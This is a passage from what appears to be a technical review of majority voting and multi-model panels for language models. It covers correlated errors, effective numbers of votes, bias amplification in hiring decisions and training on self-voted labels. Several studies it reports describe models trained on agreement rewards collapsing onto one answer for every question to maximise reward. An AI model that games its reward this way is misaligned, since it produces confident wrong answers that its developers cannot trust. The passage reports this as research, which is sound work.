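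The contract study gives only partial support to the idea that agreement is better evidence when the request is varied. Claude Sonnet 5 answered an unchanged request 12 times for each of 30 contracts. Its answers were unanimous on 29 contracts and right on 24 of those. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the request, its answers were unanimous on only 23 contracts but right on 22 of those. For the other three models, varying the request barely changed how often a unanimous answer was right.

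## Does polling different models remove shared errors?

Polling different models removes some shared errors, but far fewer than would be expected from the number of models. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and in several tests a vote among many models was less accurate than the best single model. Voting works better when the models are about equally accurate and fail on different questions.

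### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more versions failed together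 on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes in their programs. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot the case where they form an angle of 180 degrees. One explanation from Knight and Leveson is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

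The result annoyed some supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that a vote may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that the finding might not extend to other programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometrical error. They used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle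 that contains them.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused over half of all the individual failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two of the three programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the vote gave the same wrong answer.

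### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement when both were wrong |
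|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree one time in three. Most HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, which lowers that rate to one in nine.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers would also choose the same wrong answer to a good trick question more often than chance. But shared wrong answers do the same damage to a majority vote whether they come from similar training or from a cleverly written option.

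Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on their errors. But pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Some of this may be a selection effect, because an accurate model gets only the harder questions wrong, and those may have the most tempting wrong options.

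Models sold by different companies may not be different models. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

Two models can seldom be wrong on the same question, yet almost always give the same wrong answer when they are. A second model could help in the tests by Tan and colleagues described in the previous section because it rarely made the errors that the first model repeated in every sample.

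Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If one model accepts a fraction p₁ of false claims, the other accepts p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, then both accept

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from the correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims, and independent errors account for 4 percentage points of that. Suppose replacing one of them with a model from another family lowers r to 0.26. The shared errors fall to 8.2% if the new model also accepts 20% of false claims, but only to 9.5% if it accepts 25%.

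Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average values of r within and across families for 15 open models, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the share of claims that both wrongly accepted from 9.8% to only 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. A designer who picks a second model only because another company made it may therefore gain very little.

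### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this kind of correlation as a number of effective votes. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. Kohli calls the models judges, but each one answered a three-option question, so the panel was a multi-model vote.

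To derive the effective number of votes, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose there are k judges, every score has the same variance v, and every pair of scores has the same correlation r. The variance of the average score is

[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The numerator on the left adds up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, each of which is rv. The average of n independent scores would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

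n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli measured an average correlation (r) of 0.391. At that correlation, a panel of nine judges is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to 1.95 and a hundred to 2.52. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) polled 32 models on the same three question collections that Kohli used and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The 32 models also did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people at predicting how a large group of people would divide among the answers.

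Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. With nine independent judges of the same quality, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. The majority was right on 72.0% of all questions, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns.

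Some of those errors are debatable. A third of the questions came from the group on which people disagreed most, so a model could be marked wrong for choosing a reasonable minority reading. Kohli's simulation accounted for question difficulty and attributed only about 7% of the shortfall to it. But it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss what makes a question hard for a model.

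The effective number of votes measures how much the panel's error count varies from question to question, but it does not determine how often the majority is right (*Unanimously Bullish*, 2026). In that study of stock-trading signals, the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were almost perfectly correlated (0.96), so the effective number of votes was only 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model, while three independent voters would have reached 64.9%.

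### Is the panel better than its best member?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and more hopeful paper, made panels popular. It used three small models to grade answers to factual questions and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The table gives each judge's agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

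| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725, so its poor result there was partly due to its instructions.

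Kohli argues that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Their panel also beat each of its members on two of the three sets, though by no more than 0.014. The two papers are compatible if the outcome depends on how much better the best member is than the others. Verga and colleagues' three models were close in quality. On Kohli's three sets, the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%.

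Other panels vary in whether they clearly improve on their best member. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, and the best of ten three-judge panels was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product data for online shops. It beat each of its members, although its effective number of votes by Kohli's formula was only about 2.6. A low effective number therefore doesn't rule out a useful gain.

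Comparing a panel with its best member also assumes that the designer knows which member is best. The best member was Qwen3-32B on Kohli's first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A panel offers some protection against choosing the wrong model when the designer has no test set. A designer who has one can usually do as well or better by choosing the model that scores highest on it.

### What if every model is wrong?

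A vote can only return an answer that at least one of the models gave. The same is true of a router, which sends each question to the model that seems most suitable, and a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the first answer seems doubtful. Josef Chen (2026) uses this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to set a ceiling on accuracy. If all the models are wrong together on a fraction β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than a fraction 1 − β.

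Many studies report the average correlation between pairs of models, but β can't be calculated from that average. The table shows why, using two hypothetical sets of 100 two-choice questions.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly one model wrong | 30 (10 for each model) | 0 |
| Exactly two models wrong | 0 | 30 (10 for each pair) |
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
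| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation of each pair | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 70% |
| Ceiling for any choice among the answers | 90% | 100% |

In both sets, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so the models' accuracy, correlations and effective number of votes are identical. But voting raises accuracy by ten points in set A and lowers it by ten in set B. A perfect router would always be right in set B, because on every question at least one model is right. A designer has to look at all the models' answers together to tell such cases apart.

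Josef Chen did this for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

On MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and the answer key may be wrong for a few of them.

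The perfect ceiling on GPQA owes much to luck, because with four options and 52 models, at least one will almost always pick the right answer. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, every model was wrong on ten of them, or 12.7%. A designer who measures the ceiling on a multiple-choice test may therefore overestimate how well a system can do when it has to write its own answers.

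Working systems also fall well short of the ceiling. Chen tried four automatic routers on an easier mixture of questions, and none did clearly better than always using the best model. Simple voting did worse. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average two points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier mixture, and ten points less on a harder test.

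Those groups mixed strong and weak models. Chen also compared votes among three models, drawn from six of similar accuracy (74% to 87%), with votes over three samples from the single best model. The mixed vote was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points, and it was ahead in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples from one model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the 2.0-point advantage was not statistically significant.

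### A vote of 125 on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether much larger votes improve accuracy. They drew 25 samples from each of five open models, for 125 votes per question, and tried five ways of combining them. The questions covered common sense, facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. No method was consistently more accurate than a single sample, and on the forecasts every method did about as well as tossing a coin.

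The test was too small to detect modest gains. It had 100 questions in each of three categories and 35 in the fourth, so a score could easily be off by eight or nine points. On the factual questions, one model's vote was six points more accurate than its average sample, and another's was two points better. The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models could answer. Single samples from the five models were right on only 10% to 28% of them, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so a vote was bound to do badly.

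Wrong votes on a yes-or-no question all go to the same answer instead of splitting among several. Mathematically, this should make such questions a less favourable setting for a vote, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

In another of their experiments, the models saw 10,000 strings of random characters and had to pick A, B, C or D after each, with no right answer. Agreement between different models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as high as 0.35. Kappa corrects for a general preference for one letter, so the models must have reacted to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Models can therefore agree without sharing any knowledge of the subject.

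#### The Surprisingly Popular rule

One of the five methods, the Surprisingly Popular rule, is meant to select the correct answer even when only a minority of voters give it. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% say yes, and they expect 95% to say yes. The other 20% correctly say no, and they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". The rule selects "no" because it gets 20% of the votes, more than predicted.

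The rule works only if a minority answers correctly and predicts the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among language models. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Their appendix instead reports large gains from the rule on the same questions, but their results for individual models do not support this. In those results, the rule was right on 8% to 29% of the questions, and at best it beat a plain vote by about five percentage points, or two questions out of 35.

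#### Does voting in mathematics depend on a verifier?

Wang and colleagues achieved their gains on school math problems with self-consistency, which counts final answers and uses no verifier. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute voting's success in mathematics to verifiers that filter out wrong answers, but that doesn't explain these gains.

Data in the same paper also count against the explanation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The most common answer was wrong on between 3.9% and 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. Choosing the most common answer would therefore have been right on at least 74% of them without a verifier. On the harder AIME competition, the weakest model's most common answer was wrong on 75.8% of problems.

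Voting works in mathematics, as elsewhere, because the correct answer is often the most common one. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears in only a few samples, so it matters most on the problems where a vote fails.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a multi-model vote in law, where errors have consequences. Fifteen models, without access to the internet or legal texts, answered 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed.

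| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true when it is compared with using the best of the 15 models. Compared with picking one of the 15 at random, voting would have gained almost ten points on average. But anyone able to run this test could have found the best model and used it alone, paying for one answer instead of 15.

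When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper describes the group as knowing the answer to 98.4% of the questions, which is too generous, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer about 99% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions had problems that more votes could not have fixed. Two concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, so a sixteenth model given the same prompt would have lacked it too. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training, and one had a misprint in an answer option.

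### What makes a second opinion useful?

Models in a vote should be about equally accurate. On questions with two possible answers, adding two models that are each right 75% of the time to one that is right 90% of the time leaves accuracy at exactly 90%, even if all three err independently. If the two weaker models' errors have a correlation of 0.39, accuracy drops to 84%, because those models overrule the stronger one more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

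Members should also fail on different cases, which a designer can check only on cases with known answers. In *SynthAVE*, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Adding a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt. Li and colleagues compared panels of five or seven judges with panels of the most accurate individuals. Replacing one or two of the top judges with much lower-ranked ones made the panels more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth, but they mostly made the same mistakes.

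This is compatible with the need for equal accuracy, because Li and colleagues chose each replacement by its effect on the whole panel and kept it only if accuracy did not suffer. Adding a weak model in the hope that it will be different is less likely to help, as Josef Chen's groups of three showed.

A second opinion helps most when it rests on different evidence. In the Colombian test, one model with the text of the missing resolution would have been more useful than any number of models without it. In medicine, a second model with access to a patient's earlier scans may catch an error that ten models given only the latest scan would all repeat. Running code or looking up a statute also adds information that the first answer did not use. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues name outside checks like these and models trained on separate data as the changes that could make larger votes more truthful.

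When two models have the same evidence, their disagreement can still help flag errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the second model disagreed on about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model had accepted. A system could send those cases to a person. Both models accepted the other 60%, so comparing their answers would not have flagged those errors. A second model can also try to correct the first one's answer, and a later section compares the cost of this with the cost of voting.

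Some of those silent errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

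## How can voting entrench a bias?

If a model slightly favours one kind of answer, a majority vote over enough samples will return that answer almost every time. If a developer also trains the model on its own majority answers, each round of training makes the winning answer more common, whether or not it is right.

### A slight lean between equals

Suppose an employer asks a model to choose between two equally qualified applicants, A and B, and a single sample picks A 55% of the time. Neither choice is correct, but the formula for majority votes still applies, with A in place of the correct answer. The table shows how often the vote picks A at three levels of bias.

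| Samples | One sample picks A 51% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| 25 | 54% | 69% | 85% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | 100% |

Few employers would draw 101 samples, and with five the change is small. But greedy decoding can have the full effect with one sample. If the model answers with just a name, greedy decoding always picks the more probable one, so a 55% preference becomes 100%.

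As with accuracy, the effect of voting depends on how often the model gives each answer in a particular case, not on its average across cases. A model that picks the man every time in 55% of pairs and the woman every time in the rest also favours men 55% of the time overall, but voting would leave that figure unchanged.

Measured biases are mostly small. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models approved male and female applicants. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, one favoured men, and two showed no clear gap. Voting could widen or close such a gap, depending on the approval rates. If each man had a 47.1% chance of approval and each woman 52.9%, a majority vote over 101 answers per applicant would widen the gap from 5.8 points to about 44. If the chances were 80% and 85.8%, the vote would approve nearly everyone and the gap would disappear. An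 employer therefore needs to measure the gap in the voted decisions, not in single answers.

### Consistency or a lottery

Consistent decisions have advantages. An applicant who applies twice gets the same result, nobody gains by resubmitting until the answer changes, and an auditor can reproduce the decision. If A is the better candidate, the vote works as intended when it turns a 55% preference for A into a near-certainty.

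When applicants are equally qualified, however, consistency can't make the choice more accurate, and it can make the same applicant lose repeatedly. Suppose an applicant from the less favoured group faces an equally qualified rival at each of ten employers that use the same model. The applicant would lose all ten times about once in 1,000 if each employer tossed a coin, about once in 400 if each used one sample from the model, and about once in five or six if each took a majority vote over 101 samples. A coin toss is also arbitrary, but it doesn't consistently favour one group.

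*Monocultural Biases* (2026) notes that discrimination used to vary widely between firms, so a person whom one employer rejected unfairly could try another. It warns that if many firms use language models with the same biases, the same people may be turned away everywhere. Buying models from different companies may not prevent this, since Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often make the same errors.

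A vote can reduce a bias if most of the voters don't share it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studied models that prefer résumés written by a language model to those written by people. Adding two small Llama models with little of this preference to a three-way vote cut GPT-4o's measured bias from 82% to 30%. But the two small models could also outvote GPT-4o on everything else, and the bias figure doesn't measure whether the panel still chose the better candidates.

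An employer can also let the system declare a tie, and then draw lots or look for further evidence. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives models credit for declining to choose between equally qualified candidates. Two studies of older kinds of machine learning offer rules for when a system should decline.

### Decisions that depend on the training run

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, asked how often a prediction about a person would change if the developer retrained the model on slightly different data. They trained models on random resamples of the training data, usually 101, and compared the models' predictions for the same people.

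They call their measure self-consistency, but it is not the voting method of that name. It is the probability that two separately trained models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ the other, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

This measure is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Samples from one model can agree even when separately trained models disagree. A language model could give the same answer about an applicant in all 101 samples, while a retrained version gave the opposite answer just as reliably. Repeated sampling from one model cannot reveal that kind of arbitrariness.

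On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people tested, meaning the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly. A majority vote would still give each of those people a definite prediction, but replacing a few of the models could reverse it.

Cooper and colleagues let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency, the probability that two of its models agree, was below a threshold, set at 0.75 in their examples. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree to reach that threshold. On the census dataset Old Adult, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered and would have been wrong on about 40% of those it declined. On COMPAS, the same threshold would have left almost half the cases undecided.

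The ensembles also had similar error rates across demographic groups on almost every dataset, even without methods to make predictions fairer. Individual models had varied so much that someone studying only a few could find a large disparity by chance. These error rates include only people for whom the ensemble made a prediction, and on Old Adult it abstained more often for men, the kind of unequal effect which a later section covers.

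### A statistical test for close votes

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) changed even less between training runs, varying only the random starting values or leaving out one training example. They trained hundreds of models on each of seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. When only the starting values varied, 57% of test cases in a small German credit dataset got different predictions from at least two of the models compared. In the other datasets, 4% to 10% of test cases did.

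The selective ensemble counts the models' votes and answers only if a lead as large as the top answer's over the second would occur less than 5% of the time when both were equally likely. Five models can never pass this test, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time by chance. If all the votes go to two answers, ten models need at least nine votes for one answer, and 20 need at least 15.

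With ten or more models, no two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test case that both answered, though a stable answer can still be wrong, as with any vote. With 20 models and varied starting values, the ensembles abstained on 16.5% of the German credit cases and on 1.4% to 3.6% of the cases in the other datasets.

Both rules can also be applied to samples from one language model, and they treat the two equal applicants very differently. The table shows the results if each sample has a 55% chance of picking A.

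| Rule | Picks A | Picks B | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 101 samples | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Black and colleagues' test, 101 samples | 16% | 0.1% | 84% |
| Black and colleagues' test, 1,001 samples | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, either number | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the employer drew lots whenever the test abstained, A would win 58% of the time with 101 samples and about 94% of the time with 1,001. The test detects whether the model has a preference, and with enough samples even a trivial preference is statistically significant. A fixed threshold for agreement treats a weak preference as a tie no matter how many samples the employer draws. Neither rule can detect a strong bias, because the votes would not be close.

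### Training a model on its own votes

Voting can change the model as well as the decisions. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used the majority answer instead.

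For each question, the system draws 64 samples and takes the most common answer as the label. Samples that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The system updates the model using 32 of the samples, then repeats the process with new samples from the updated model. It trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. In mathematics, a single answer from the trained model was, on average, more accurate than a majority vote over the original model's answers.

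Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish responses before the test's 3,072-token cutoff. A smaller model in the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, initially scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, lower than on problems of medium difficulty. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response on them from 2,339 tokens to 624.

Zuo and colleagues also explain why training with majority answers as labels can work when many of those labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Most samples were wrong in different ways, so they did not match the label and correctly received no reward.

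But that 92% can mislead. Suppose three of ten samples share a wrong answer, two are correct, and the other five are all wrong in different ways. The five scattered errors correctly earn 0, so half the rewards are right. But the vote rewards only the shared wrong answer and penalizes the correct answer along with the rest.

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 40% of the time and the correct answer 35% of the time. Suppose also that the vote includes enough samples for the more common answer to win, and that each round of training multiplies the winning answer's odds by 1.5.

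| Rounds of training | Leading wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 84% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

When a wrong answer wins the first vote, training rewards it and makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Eventually every sample gives that answer and earns the same reward, which leaves no learning signal for a training method that compares samples with one another. The correct answer no longer appears, so training can't reinforce it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under this reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

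An ordinary vote would also have returned the wrong answer here, but it would have left the model unchanged, and a user who drew more samples would still have seen disagreement among them. After training, almost every sample gives the wrong answer, so the user no longer gets that warning.

More samples cannot correct a label when the model's most likely answer is wrong, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the example above, a vote over 64 samples would return the correct answer in the first round about one time in three, and a larger vote would do so less often.

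Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. They found that most of the reported gains came from making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. More problems went from right to wrong than the model learned to solve. The damage was irreversible once the vote settled on a wrong answer.

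### Collapse onto one answer

Longer training can cause a more general failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, which roughly doubled its accuracy on new competition problems. On a hard training set of 17,398 problems, though, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every question.

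A model rewarded for agreement among its samples can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question, which can be easier to learn than solving hard problems. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw models converge on one answer for whole batches of different questions.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a model trained on majority votes collapsed in mathematics, it still scored about as well as before on tests of code and general knowledge. Its mathematical reasoning stayed mostly well structured but ended with a consistent but wrong answer. A developer who tested only other subjects, or only skimmed the reasoning, could miss the failure.

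Collapse is common but not inevitable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed under prolonged training on its own signals, except one specialized in mathematics. Haoyu Wang and colleagues tried the TTRL method on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three.

### When wrong labels cancel out

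*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a reason why training on votes so often succeeds. A developer updates the model on many questions at once, and in their tests a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the correct labels push it in a common direction.

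They tested this by corrupting correct labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the update's alignment with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means no relation. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

In the main training run, 66 hard problems that the model did not train on started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of them had a correct one after 20 steps, so wrong majorities are not always permanent. But training on the true answers worked better. It raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to only 77.2%. The runs were also short, and small errors had already begun to accumulate slightly faster than expected by chance.

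A social bias is unlikely to cancel in this way, because it pushes in the same direction in case after case. The hiring model favours one group 55% of the time when candidates are equal. If a developer trained it on votes of 64 samples, about 79% of the labels would favour that group. The updated model would then favour the group more often, and the next set of labels would be even more one-sided. Wilson and colleagues, who studied mathematics, also expect voted labels to fail where the same misconception affects many questions.

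### What stops the loop

The most direct remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to verify answers before the system chooses a label, so a less common correct answer can beat a popular wrong one. This works only where such a tool exists, which is often the case for calculations and code.

Developers can also filter the labels. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if it meets strict standards of agreement. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the one-third of problems with the highest agreement, and it kept improving through three passes over the data. But a filter based on agreement doesn't remove errors that the model makes consistently, which Ding found to be common on hard science questions.

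Other methods weaken the loop without checking the answers. Lin and colleagues reduce or suspend updates when a vote is becoming fixed, and keep some of the minority answers in training. Ye and colleagues exclude the words of the final answer from the update, so the model can't earn more reward just by repeating a popular answer. Their version avoided collapse, and with Qwen2.5-7B it scored 43.3% on average, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers.

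Fixing the labels in advance also breaks the loop, because the updated model no longer produces its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model and got stable training with similar accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, however, labels from the original model were much less useful than fresh ones. Fixed labels also preserve any bias the original model had.

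Early stopping needs only a small set of questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their training problems, about 170, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on the other tests. Such a set would not reveal a growing preference between equal applicants, because those cases have no correct answer. To catch that, a developer would need to test the model on matched pairs of applicants during training and stop if its choices became more one-sided.

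## Which voting rule fits when one mistake is worse than another?

When a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, raising the alarm on fewer than half of the votes can greatly reduce the total harm from mistakes. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous cases are, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how reliable a single vote is.

A simple majority treats both mistakes alike. With five votes, either verdict, dangerous or safe, needs three. Under a k-of-n rule, the system flags a case as dangerous if at least k of the n votes are for "dangerous", and the designer chooses k. The threshold can range from a single vote (k = 1) to a unanimous vote (k = n). Lowering k reduces misses (dangerous cases passed as safe) but increases false alarms.

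### An example with unequal costs

Suppose a system checks 10,000 prescriptions, 200 of which are dangerous. A miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Each sample flags a dangerous prescription with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.1, and the samples for a given prescription are independent.

Under a two-of-five rule, the system misses a dangerous prescription if at most one sample flags it. This has probability 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.031, which gives about 6.2 misses. At least two samples flag a safe prescription with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.081, which gives 798 false alarms. The total harm from both kinds of error equals that of 1,414 false alarms.

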